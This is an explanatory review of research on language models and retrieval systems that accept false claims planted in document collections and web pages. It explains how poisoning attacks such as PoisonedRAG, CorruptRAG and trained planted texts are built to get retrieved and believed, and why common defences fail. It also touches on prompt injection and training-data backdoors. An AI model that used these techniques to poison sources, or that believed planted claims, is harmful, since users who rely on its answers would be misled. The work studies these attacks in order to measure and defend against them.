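# Credulity of language models toward false claims planted in web pages and document collections

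## What does it mean to call a language model credulous?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models. A model's stored knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without looking anything up. Papers usually call this parametric knowledge, because it is held in the model's numerical parameters. Stored knowledge has gaps and ends roughly where the training data ended, so many systems also fetch documents from an organisation's files or the open web, and the model writes its answer from those.

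When a language model answers from retrieved documents, its answer depends partly on whoever wrote them. A planted claim is a false statement that an attacker, or an experimenter simulating an attack, places in content that a model may retrieve. Credulity means accepting a claim more readily than the available evidence warrants. A model accepts a claim when it states the claim as fact, recommends a product on the basis of it, or takes an action that would make sense if the claim were true. "Accepting" here describes the model's output and implies nothing about an inner state.

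### How a false page gets into an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the Tarnwell filter jug, an invented product, removes lead from tap water. The jug does not, but its seller wants chatbots to say that it does.

A consumer charity answers such questions with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches relevant documents and a model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name and combined a model's stored knowledge with a searchable collection of text. Part of the appeal was that people can inspect and revise the collection, or replace it as the world changes.

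*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) divides such a system into a knowledge base, a retriever and a language model. The knowledge base is the fixed collection, here the charity's own guides, some news articles and a copy of Wikipedia. The retriever converts the question and every passage in the collection into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It keeps the few passages, say five, whose embeddings are closest to the question's. (Some retrievers look for shared words instead.) The system puts those five passages into the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer. The rest of the collection isn't in the prompt, so a hundred sound articles on water filters make no difference if none ranks in the top five.

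The seller can first plant a false claim when the charity assembles the knowledge base. Zou and colleagues list several ways to do this: editing a Wikipedia page, publishing fake news or running a website that the collection draws on, or getting an insider to add a document to private files. They cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Knowledge-base poisoning means deliberately inserting documents to produce a chosen answer. Misinformation pollution is a broader term that also covers false passages added by accident.

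Once a planted passage is in the collection, the retriever still has to select it before the model can read it. The retriever would pass over a page about the jug's handle, but a page that opens with the customer's question, nearly word for word, will probably reach the model. The model then has to answer using both that page and any genuine passages the retriever found.

A search agent is a language model that issues its own web searches, reads pages and decides when to answer, rather than working from a fixed collection. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce what it does to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets (the short summaries under each result), and a fetch returns the text of one page. An agent asked about the jug might search for "Tarnwell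 jug lead", open two results, search again for an independent laboratory test, then stop and answer.

Systems vary in how much of the search process they leave to the model. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested a simple workflow that sends the user's exact words to Google and has the model answer from the results, which is close to RAG with the web as its knowledge base. It also tested models that write their own queries, and a "deep research" design in which the model splits the question into several, searches for each, and then decides whether it has enough information.

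Each of the agent's actions gives the seller an opening. To exploit the search, the seller needs a page that ranks well for both the original question and the follow-ups an agent is likely to try. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, assume an attacker of about this strength, who can publish pages but cannot alter the search engine's ranking, take over Wikipedia or a government site, or see the agent's instructions. Search engines can draw a result's snippet from a description that the site's owner writes, so the claim about lead can appear there even if the page itself never mentions lead. An agent that does not open the page will not find this out. Yu and colleagues observed agents failing to open pages and call the habit surface-level skimming. Fetching a page brings in its text, sometimes including text that a browser hides from human readers.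 An agent that stops after one plausible page loses its main advantage over a plain RAG system, which is that it can go and check.

If the agent does check, it may find a knowledge conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) repeats a common classification of these conflicts. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts the model's stored knowledge. For example, the seller's page says that the jug removes lead, but the model learned in training that jugs of this type do not. In an inter-context conflict, the documents contradict one another, as when a laboratory report disagrees with the seller's page. In an intra-memory conflict, which can occur without any documents, the model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. Sometimes there is no conflict because nobody else has written about the subject. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues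 (2025) use the term data void for topics that good sources barely cover, so that whatever exists dominates the results. An invented ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists, for example, has no other sources to contradict it.

### Planted claims, hidden instructions and poisoned training data

People often confuse planted claims with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content so that a model obeys them. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, illustrates the difference with two websites that each offer airline tickets for £100. One adds an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other adds only the information that buyers will get 90% of the price back after three days. This is useful if it is true and harmful if it is a lie. Schlichtkrull calls the deceptive version an "attack by content", and a planted claim is an attack of this type.

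Prompt injection and planted false claims exploit different things. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), prompt injection works because applications combine the developer's instructions and strangers' text in natural language, with no reliable way to separate them. If engineers fixed that completely, so that no model ever obeyed a sentence from a web page, the seller's page about lead would still work as well as before, because the model should be using web pages as evidence. A filter that looks for commands would also miss the page, since it contains none.

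Chen and colleagues compared how models respond to hidden commands and to hidden false evidence. They gave 13 models 44 recommendation tasks each and planted text in the invisible parts of a page. The text was either a command addressed to the agent or made-up evidence in the third person, while the visible page and the hiding places stayed the same. The command produced the attacker's recommendation in 2 of 572 cases, and the false evidence did so in 14. Eight of those 14 came from the 44 tasks given to Gemini-3-Flash, so the averages are weak evidence about models in general. But that model's results show that a model that almost never obeys hidden commands can still accept hidden false claims fairly often.

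Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. The taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US standards agency NIST (2025) groups attacks by what the attacker controls. It puts knowledge-base poisoning under indirect prompt injection because in both cases the attacker controls material the system reads while running. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) groups attacks by mechanism and lists misinformation separately. A headline figure for "injection" may therefore include or exclude planted claims.

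Training-data poisoning is a separate problem, in which an attacker's text goes into the material a model learns from, before anyone asks it a question. In the best-known recent result, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models produced gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally. The documents didn't teach them any false claim about the world, and the result doesn't show how many web pages it takes to mislead a search agent.

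Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, come closer. They trained models on false statements and found that the models repeated them in answers. Even so, a falsehood learned in training has become stored knowledge, so when the model answers, there is no page to open, no author to look up and no second source to compare. The chapters of evidence that follow concern claims a model reads in documents while answering, which can at least be weighed. The same page can reach a model both ways, if a search engine indexes it this week and a developer collects it for training next year.

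### Retrieving, citing, repeating, endorsing

Even researchers who study planted claims count different events. A system retrieves the seller's page when the page reaches the model. It cites the page when it lists the page as a source, perhaps to warn against it. It repeats the claim when its answer contains the claim in some form, such as "the manufacturer says the jug removes lead". It endorses the claim when it tells the user that the jug removes lead or advises buying one for that purpose.

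An audit by Alyukov and colleagues shows that a chatbot can cite a planted source without supporting the false claim, or support the claim without citing the source. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked false claims to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 34 (8%) referred to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, and 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Only four (about 1%) used a Pravda link to support it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had earlier reported a figure of 33% for the same network. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard's prompts were obscure and that its count combined claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. About a third of the answers that mentioned Pravda sites without supporting the claim presented them as one side of "conflicting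 reports". These answers are hard to classify because they could leave a reader thinking that the matter was open.

The usual measure in security research is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of test cases in which the system gives the answer or recommendation the attacker wanted. Zou and colleagues compute it over a set of target questions, each with a wrong answer fixed in advance. In their set-up, the system must first retrieve the planted text, so a failure at retrieval lowers the rate. Chen and colleagues guarantee the attacker's page a place in the results. Their ASR is the chance that the model endorses the attacker's claim once it has been given the page, and it would overstate the risk to a user whose search never returns that page.

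The choice of which event to count matters at least as much. Schlichtkrull gave 19 models a single misleading document, presented as a search result, and asked whether it belonged in a summary for the user. With no protection, the models passed it on in 62 to 98% of cases. Chen and colleagues placed false pages in a list of up to ten results and counted only recommendations, and overall ASR ran from 0 to 31%. Their models were newer, which may explain some of the gap. But including a document in a summary is a much lower bar than recommending what it sells, so the difference between the two ranges isn't good evidence of a trend.

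### How much belief is too much

None of these counts measures credulity directly, because credulity is a relation between an answer and the evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the relevant standard evidence proportionism: a rational believer's confidence in a claim should match the total evidence for it. Bayes' rule turns that into arithmetic, and is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

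posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the new evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

If one in ten cheap filter jugs removes lead, the prior odds that the Tarnwell jug does are 1 to 9. The agent then finds a page reporting a successful laboratory test. Suppose such a page would exist for 40% of the jugs that remove lead and, because some sellers make false claims, for 10% of those that do not. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4. The posterior odds are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

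The page has tripled the probability that the jug removes lead, so an agent that ignored it would be making a mistake. But the claim is still more likely false than true. A proportionate answer would be that one page reports a successful test, that nothing else confirms it, and that nobody should rely on the jug to remove lead. The credulous answer is "Yes, it removes lead", as if the probability were near 100%. To raise the probability from 10% to 99%, the page would need a likelihood ratio of 891.

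By this standard, a model can be wrong without being credulous. If half of all such jugs removed lead, the same page would raise the probability to 80%, and "probably yes" would be a reasonable answer even though it was false. Schlichtkrull calls persuadability a feature, because an agent that no document could persuade would be useless for research. A model can also err by believing too little. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 resisted all of the attacks by Chen and colleagues, but it also rejected OpenClaw, which is real agent software, in 8 of 10 runs that contained no false material.

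An attack success rate (ASR) measures neither the prior odds of a claim nor the likelihood ratio of the page that makes it. A high ASR is therefore evidence of credulity only if the planted page was weak evidence or the model had access to better evidence. Likelihood ratios are also hard to estimate on the web. A second page making the same claim multiplies the odds by its full ratio only if its author did not get the claim from the first page. A seller who knows which details make a page convincing can also include them whether or not the product works, which moves the ratio closer to 1.

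## What happens when false passages are mixed into a document collection?

Early work on retrieval mostly assumed a trustworthy collection, usually Wikipedia. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*. They had a language model write false passages, mixed these into two large collections, and measured how many more questions the systems then got wrong. The models they tested are old, but many later experiments use variations of the same design.

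### One false document per question

The first collection was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million 100-word passages. Pan and colleagues paired it with 1,500 general-knowledge questions from the standard benchmark Natural Questions. The second held 3.3 million news passages, paired with 1,534 questions about COVID-19 in 2020. For each question, the researchers had a language model make up a short, plausible wrong answer. One question was about the minimum effectiveness that Anthony Fauci, a US government scientist, hoped for in a COVID-19 vaccine in June 2020. The correct answer was 70%, and the made-up answer was 50%.

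GPT-3.5 then produced false text in four ways:

- For accidental errors, it received only the question and wrote a background document. Anything false in the result was its own mistake.
- For supporting articles, it received the question and the wrong answer, and wrote a document in support of that answer.
- For minimal edits, it also received a genuine article, and changed as few details as possible to make the article support the wrong answer. *MIRAGE* (2026), a later test of defences, relies on similar edits.
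- For restatements, it rephrased the wrong answer in ten different ways and added nothing else. The result was a list of ten sentences, each giving Fauci's minimum as 50%.

Pan and colleagues tested each method separately, adding one false document per question. The false passages made up at most 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection and about 0.1% of the news collection. They estimated that a 200-word false document cost between one and four cents to produce.

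They tried two retrievers and two readers, which are the models that write the answers. BM25 retrieves passages by looking for shared words, while DPR compares embeddings. One reader, FiD, is a smaller model that specialises in combining evidence from many passages, and it received 100. The other, GPT-3.5, received ten. The scores below are exact match, the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is the same as an accepted reference answer.

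| Questions | Retriever and reader | Clean | Accidental errors | Supporting articles | Minimal edits | Restatements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encyclopedic | DPR, FiD | 49.73 | 47.40 | 42.27 | 42.80 | 30.53 |
| Encyclopedic | BM25, FiD | 41.20 | 39.27 | 32.87 | 32.40 | 14.60 |
| Encyclopedic | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 37.13 | 35.07 | 30.07 | 27.33 | 23.67 |
| Encyclopedic | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 28.20 | 28.33 | 22.60 | 19.20 | 3.53 |
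| News | DPR, FiD | 23.60 | 20.14 | 15.65 | 19.30 | 11.73 |
| News | BM25, FiD | 29.01 | 18.93 | 13.47 | 23.13 | 9.07 |
| News | DPR, GPT-3.5 | 20.47 | 16.75 | 13.75 | 15.38 | 9.32 |
| News | BM25, GPT-3.5 | 32.59 | 19.80 | 13.40 | 24.67 | 8.60 |

On the encyclopedic questions, restatements lowered the best system's exact-match score from 49.73 to 30.53 and the worst system's from 28.20 to 3.53. The paper's headline figure, a degradation of "up to 87%", is the worst system's loss of 24.67 of its 28.20 points. BM25 with FiD lost slightly more points, 26.60, but this was 65% of its higher starting score. Exact match measures only whether answers are right, so none of these figures is an attack success rate, which would show how often a system gave the planted answer.

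### Why crude restatements did the most damage

Restatements did more damage than any other method in all eight rows. Part of the reason is that retrievers that look for shared words, such as BM25, tend to rank a list highly when it repeats the question's key words ten times. On encyclopedic questions, at least one restated passage reached BM25's top ten 96.8% of the time, compared with 29.4% for supporting articles.

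But retrieval can't be the whole explanation. With DPR, restatements and supporting articles each reached the top ten for about half of the encyclopedic questions, yet GPT-3.5, which read exactly those ten passages, scored lower with restatements (23.67) than with articles (30.07). Pan and colleagues suggest that training conditions reader models to extract answers from plausible passages, and that the models treat ten restatements as strong evidence. Ten paraphrases by one author should count as no more evidence than one. However, the experiment doesn't isolate repetition, because the restatements were also blunter than the articles and often filled two passages where an article filled one.

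Pan and colleagues say that people would spot the restatements more easily, which is plausible for a list of ten near-identical sentences, but they didn't test it. In their small human study, three college students judged 50 of the supporting articles and 50 genuine Wikipedia passages, and got 57% right, when guessing would give about 50%. The articles did less harm to the systems than the restatements did, even though people could barely tell them from Wikipedia.

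False passages usually lowered scores more on news questions than on encyclopedic ones. Supporting articles cut scores by 15 to 20% on encyclopedic questions and by 33 to 59% on news questions, though minimal edits lowered both about equally. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of good evidence. Among DPR's top 100 passages, at least one contained the correct answer for 83% of encyclopedic questions but only 58% of news questions. The first such passage ranked eighth on average for encyclopedic questions and eighteenth for news questions. False passages had less to compete with in the news collection, which was effectively a mild data void. GPT-3.5 also seems to have had less information about the events of 2020. Its accidental errors lowered scores by at most 6% on encyclopedic questions and by 15 to 39% on news questions.

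### Detectors, warnings and votes

Pan and colleagues tried several remedies on the encyclopedic questions. First, they trained a small classifier to tell machine-written passages from human ones. They scored this detector by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random fake above a random genuine passage, so guessing would score 50%. When the training examples came from the same source as the test, the detector scored 91.4 to 99.7%. When they trained it on other machine-written text in the style of Wikipedia, it scored 50.7 to 64.8%. A defender rarely knows which model an attacker will use, so the second range is closer to what a detector could achieve in practice.

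The second remedy was a warning in the prompt that a few passages might be misleading. With DPR and GPT-3.5, the warning raised the score from 30.07 to 32.53 against supporting articles but lowered it from 27.33 to 25.47 against minimal edits. It made no difference against restatements.

Voting worked better. The system sorted the retrieved passages into five groups of ten by relevance, had the reader answer once from each group, and took the most common answer. A false passage could then affect only the answer from its own group. Scores rose in relative terms by 11% against supporting articles, 12% against minimal edits and 23% against restatements. Against restatements the score went from 23.67 to 29.00, which recovers about 40% of the loss from pollution. Voting required five model calls per question instead of one.

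Giving the reader more passages to dilute the false ones didn't help. The relative fall hardly changed as the number of passages grew, and sometimes it increased. Pan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that readers base their answers on a few highly relevant passages, however many they receive.

### Giving up a correct answer

A fall in exact match doesn't show whether the model could have answered from stored knowledge. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) looked only at questions that a model gets right without any documents, and counted how often retrieved passages made it abandon the correct answer. Without documents, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. It then answered again with three passages in its prompt. In the clean condition, all three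 came from Wikipedia. In the others, one, two or all three were false passages written by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

GPT-4o gave up 28 of its 74 correct answers (37.8%) when the passages were clean and 31 (41.9%) when one of the three was false, so the first false passage added only three errors. It gave up 34 with two false passages and 42 with three. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar increase between clean passages and one false passage, from 41.7% to 47.9%.

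Oddly, genuine Wikipedia text also did damage. An automatic search had selected these clean passages, and some were probably incomplete or irrelevant. Yigit-Sert also counted an answer as wrong if it failed to state the correct fact, so a vague answer counted as an abandoned one. The confidence results fit this explanation. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive). GPT-4o's wrong answers were 1.165 points more assertive with one false passage than with only clean passages, and 1.607 points more assertive with three. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged below 0.4, so most of them were hedged.

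Unhelpful passages seem to have made the model unsure, while false passages made it confidently wrong. Asked how many neurons the human brain has, one model answered "more than 86 billion" when the passages were clean and "approximately 97 billion" when two of the three were false. If this interpretation is right, counting abandoned answers understates the effect of a single false passage, because the errors become more convincing even where they hardly become more frequent. But the evidence is thin, since it consists of one author's ratings of a few dozen wrong answers in each condition.

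### Pollution without an attacker

False passages can also enter a collection by accident, for example when a true document goes out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, such as the advice to give beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks. Like Yigit-Sert, they counted only answers that a model initially got right. A single outdated medical document, presented neutrally with its year, overturned 30% of these answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 37% in Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Many RAG systems include a similar instruction to stop the model from answering from memory.

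Larger and newer models were also vulnerable. GPT-5.5 abandoned 12 of 46 correct legal answers and 74 of 83 correct medical ones, though the medical result was apparently obtained under the stronger instruction.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can tell when a document has expired. They took 50 of the reversals and showed each old document twice, once with the current date set to when the document was still valid and once with it set later. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. A date alone doesn't prove that guidance has lapsed, so some of this failure is due to missing information rather than credulity. Missing information is a weaker explanation for the earlier test, where every model had just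 shown that it could give the current answer without the document.

Ordinary opinion can also pollute a document collection. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a test set called RAGuard from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated. The documents were 16,331 Reddit posts on the same subjects, which people had written to argue about politics and nobody had planted for the test. The models had to say whether each claim was true or false.

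All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none, even though the prompts warned that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 74.5% correct to 70.1% with one post and 68.6% with five. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from 70.0% to 66.9% with one and 57.8% with five. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed. Four of the eight did worse with five posts than with one, which fits what Pan and colleagues found about dilution. The top result was misleading for 21% of claims, while the top five included at least one misleading post for 45%. A reader who weighed the posts properly might gain little from them but wouldn't do worse on average.

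Zeng and colleagues also report that accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing, when they gave the models only misleading posts. But they labeled a post "misleading" if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict on a claim after reading only that post. Posts selected for causing errors are likely to cause them again, at least in similar models. The comparison between retrieval and no retrieval is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on these labels.

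They also gave 64 of the claims to four people. The two with little political knowledge did better with the posts than without them, and the two experts did well either way. These results suggest that the posts contained usable information, but four people are too few to establish that humans are less credulous than models.

### Irrelevant text and false text

Most of the posts in RAGuard were irrelevant rather than helpful or misleading, so distraction may explain some of the models' losses. Pu (2026) tested irrelevant and false text separately in *BELIEFRAG*. The paper's controller, also called BELIEFRAG, sits between the retriever and the model. After each search, it estimates whether the passages are relevant, whether they conflict and whether they are enough to answer the question. It can then discard weak passages and search again.

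With 80% of the passages replaced by irrelevant ones, BELIEFRAG still answered 87% of questions correctly, three points below its score on clean passages. A plain system that retrieved passages only once answered 80% correctly. False passages caused many more errors. BELIEFRAG gave the true answer on only 30% of questions and the false one on 25%, while the simpler systems gave the false answer on 35 to 41%.

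A relevance check can catch an irrelevant passage, but it doesn't catch a plausible false one, because that passage is relevant. The controller's conflict test triggered in 72% of the cases with false evidence, compared with 8% of ordinary questions, but detecting a conflict didn't show which side was right.

Helpful documents in the same prompt can greatly reduce the harm done by false ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 49 health questions and real web pages that experts had judged helpful or harmful, along with false documents written by AI. A single false document substantially reduced accuracy. For GPT-4.1, articles that an AI had written from scratch to support the wrong answer did the most harm, more than the harmful pages written by people. Accuracy largely held up when helpful documents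 were also present. But in *DRNOISE* (2026), one misleading document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%, even though the model was working as a search agent and could look for better evidence.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found much less harm despite far more pollution. They began with ten real web pages for each of 1,000 search queries and added misleading AI-written pages one at a time, until these made up two thirds of the pool. At that point, about 19% of the top ten results retrieved by BM25 were misleading pages, but the accuracy of GPT-5-nano, a small model, fell only from 68% to 66%, and just 0.5% of its citations were to misleading pages. When a language model ranked the results instead, almost no misleading pages reached the top ten.

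The most likely explanation is that these pages had no particular target. The researchers made them by swapping names and numbers in a clickbait draft, which often left the answer to the query intact. Their automatic judge rated 38% of the misleading pages as agreeing with the correct answer, compared with 52% of the real web pages. In a second run, they added AI-written summaries of the real pages. The judge rated 67% of these summaries as correct, and accuracy stayed at about 68 to 70% even when these summaries filled four fifths of the top ten. Using a detector to remove all machine-written text, as Pan and colleagues had proposed, would have discarded some of the more accurate pages in the pool.

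The share of false passages in a collection is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Pan and colleagues did serious damage with deliberate fakes that made up less than a thousandth of the encyclopedia, because each fake supported one chosen wrong answer to one known question. *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou and colleagues, uses the same principle in its attacks.

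## How is a knowledge base poisoned on purpose, and do newer models resist?

Zou and colleagues assume the attacker can add a few texts to the knowledge base but can't read the rest of it or query the model. In the stricter "black-box" version, the attacker also doesn't know which retriever the system uses.

### Getting retrieved and getting believed

A planted text must meet two conditions: the retriever has to select it, and the model has to give the planted answer after reading it. With a single planted text, ASR is therefore roughly a product:

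ASR ≈ (share of questions for which the retriever selects the text) × (share of those for which the model then gives the planted answer)

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive article might resemble the question too little to reach the top five. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one aimed at the retriever and one at the model. GPT-4 wrote the second part, which was about 30 words long. The researchers showed that part alone to a model and had GPT-4 try again if the model didn't give the intended wrong answer. GPT-4 needed fewer than three attempts on average.

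The main test used 100 factual questions from Natural Questions and a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The researchers added five planted texts per question, and the retriever gave the model the five passages closest to the question. In the black-box version, Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97% of the questions. Seven other models, including GPT-4, did so for 88 to 97%. PaLM 2's rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of web-search queries.

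The system retrieved a planted text for only three of 1,000 questions the attack did not target, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checked the system with ordinary questions would not have noticed the attack.

The 97% figure comes from conditions that favoured the attacker. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, much like the instruction that raised error rates in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues. Planted texts also made up 96% of the passages in the prompt. For most questions, the model read five passages that agreed with one another and none that disagreed, so it is debatable whether following them was unreasonable. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted texts among the five. ASR rose from 48% with one to 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five.

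They also tested each part of the text separately. The part aimed at the retriever filled all five places, but the model gave the planted answer only 3% of the time. The part aimed at the model took 48% of the places and succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, this second part alone took 99% of the places and succeeded every time.

Simple defences did little. One reworded each question before the search so that texts written for the original wording might no longer match. The attack success rate fell only from 97% to 87%, because a retriever that compares meanings still finds texts on the same subject. Another defence measured perplexity, which is how hard a language model finds it to predict a text. Garbled text has high perplexity, but GPT-4 had written the planted texts fluently, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of them would also have removed a large share of genuine texts.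 Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five left the attack success rate at 41% on HotpotQA, even though planted texts then made up only about a tenth of what the model read.

### A single planted text

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker will rarely manage to plant five texts per question. They say PoisonedRAG works only when false texts outnumber those that support the correct answer, and they limit the attacker to one false text per question.

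The limit is sensible, but the claim about PoisonedRAG is too strong. In their own tests, a single PoisonedRAG text produced the planted answer for 52 to 69% of Natural Questions, depending on the model, close to the 48% that Zou and colleagues measured with one planted text in five. This is likely because correct evidence is often scarce. Zhang and colleagues examined the top five passages for 50 ordinary questions, and for most of them fewer than three passages supported the correct answer. A single false text therefore often appears alongside only one or two correct ones, and the other passages don't settle the question.

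The CorruptRAG attack uses a text that describes the correct answer as out of date and the planted answer as the latest information. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to look up. One such text succeeded on 85 to 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset across four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. When the researchers gave the system additional correct knowledge, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 14%, but the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell only from 97% to 80% and from 95% to 81%. The models gave a great deal of weight to the claim that competing sources are out of date, although anyone can write this and it should carry little weight without support.

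CorruptRAG also got past a defence against prompt injection. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to pick out malicious texts, it caught 95% of those that contained an instruction but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts. In the CorruptRAG test, it also flagged 20% of the clean texts, a higher rate than for the malicious ones.

### Documents as real systems store them

The passages in these tests were already short. Real systems usually split whole documents into chunks before indexing them, and a split can fall in the middle of a planted text. Users also rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that earlier studies overestimated the danger because they ignored both facts.

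The researchers built a system that cut documents into chunks of 128 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and gave the model the three best matches. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama3-8B writing the answers, the best of four earlier attacks was AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented authorities. It reached an ASR of 54%. When the researchers reworded the questions, the ASR of the earlier attacks fell by a further 40 to 50%. Rewording had lowered ASR much less in the experiments by Zou and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because their planted texts entered the collection whole.

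But ordinary document processing isn't a reliable defence, because an attacker can prepare for it. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write planted texts, and rewarded it when a text ranked well with several retrievers, misled a stand-in model, survived being cut in two, worked for reworded questions and read fluently. These texts averaged 31 words, compared with 115 for AuthChain. On the same Harry Potter questions, their ASR was 88%, and rewording lowered it by only 7%. Without the training for cuts and rewording, ASR was about 60%. The attack worked almost equally well on models not used in training, with an ASR of 86 to 92% across a group that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

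Some of this success may be due to the questions. One asks which house now has the Quaffle, a ball in the books' fictional sport, and the answer depends on the moment in a particular match. No model could answer that from stored knowledge, so a planted text was less likely to conflict with what the model had learned.

The choice of test collection also mattered in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench, compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question sets and ten expanded versions of them. Attacks did well on the standard sets and significantly worse on the expanded ones. Most papers report figures for Natural Questions, including the review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which compares 13 attacks. Those figures are therefore probably closer to a worst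 case than to an average.

### Cheaper models and frontier models

Most of the models in the early experiments are now obsolete. The most useful comparison with later models is *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), which tested five attacks, each with a single planted document, on eight models and three question sets. Each combination used 100 questions that the system answered correctly without the planted document, so every successful attack meant the loss of a correct answer.

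The four cheaper models were Mistral-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The researchers called the other four, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, frontier models. Four of the attacks already existed: a single PoisonedRAG text, AuthChain, CorruptRAG and a direct instruction to give the planted answer, which is a prompt injection rather than a planted claim. The researchers' own attack, DenialRAG, adds a text that names the correct answer, denies it and explains why earlier sources supposedly got it wrong. The table gives average ASR across the three question sets, in percent.

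| What the planted document does | Attack | Cheaper models | Frontier models | Fall in points | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the false answer | PoisonedRAG | 54.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 34.0 | 53.7 | 40.7 |
| Cites invented authorities | AuthChain | 73.9 | 49.3 | 24.6 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 38.0 |
| Gives an instruction | Prompt injection | 77.8 | 57.8 | 20.0 | 45.3 | 94.0 | 54.7 |
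| Presents the answer as newer information | CorruptRAG | 76.5 | 64.7 | 11.8 | 45.7 | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| Denies the correct answer | DenialRAG | 83.5 | 53.2 | 30.3 | 52.3 | 69.3 | 39.7 |

Every attack was weaker on the frontier models. DenialRAG, the strongest attack on the cheaper models, lost more than a third of its success. CorruptRAG lost about 15%, the smallest relative fall, and became the strongest attack on the frontier models. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a capable model can check a flat contradiction against its stored knowledge but can't do the same for a claim that something has changed since its training.

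GPT-5.5's results fit this explanation well. Its ASR was about 40% when the document stated the false answer, cited authorities for it or denied the correct one, but 79% when the document presented the false answer as new, slightly above the average for the cheaper models. An attack counted as a success if the planted answer appeared anywhere in the response, so a response that mentioned it only to reject it would count. This could inflate the 79% figure, but DenialRAG documents could prompt the same kind of response, and GPT-5.5's ASR was far lower on those.

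Even so, the explanation only partly justifies the models' credulity. Some questions in these sets have answers that can't go out of date, such as who wrote the theme music for *Mission: Impossible*, so a document that describes the established composer as old information should look suspicious. Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't separate questions with changeable answers from the rest, which would have tested their explanation directly.

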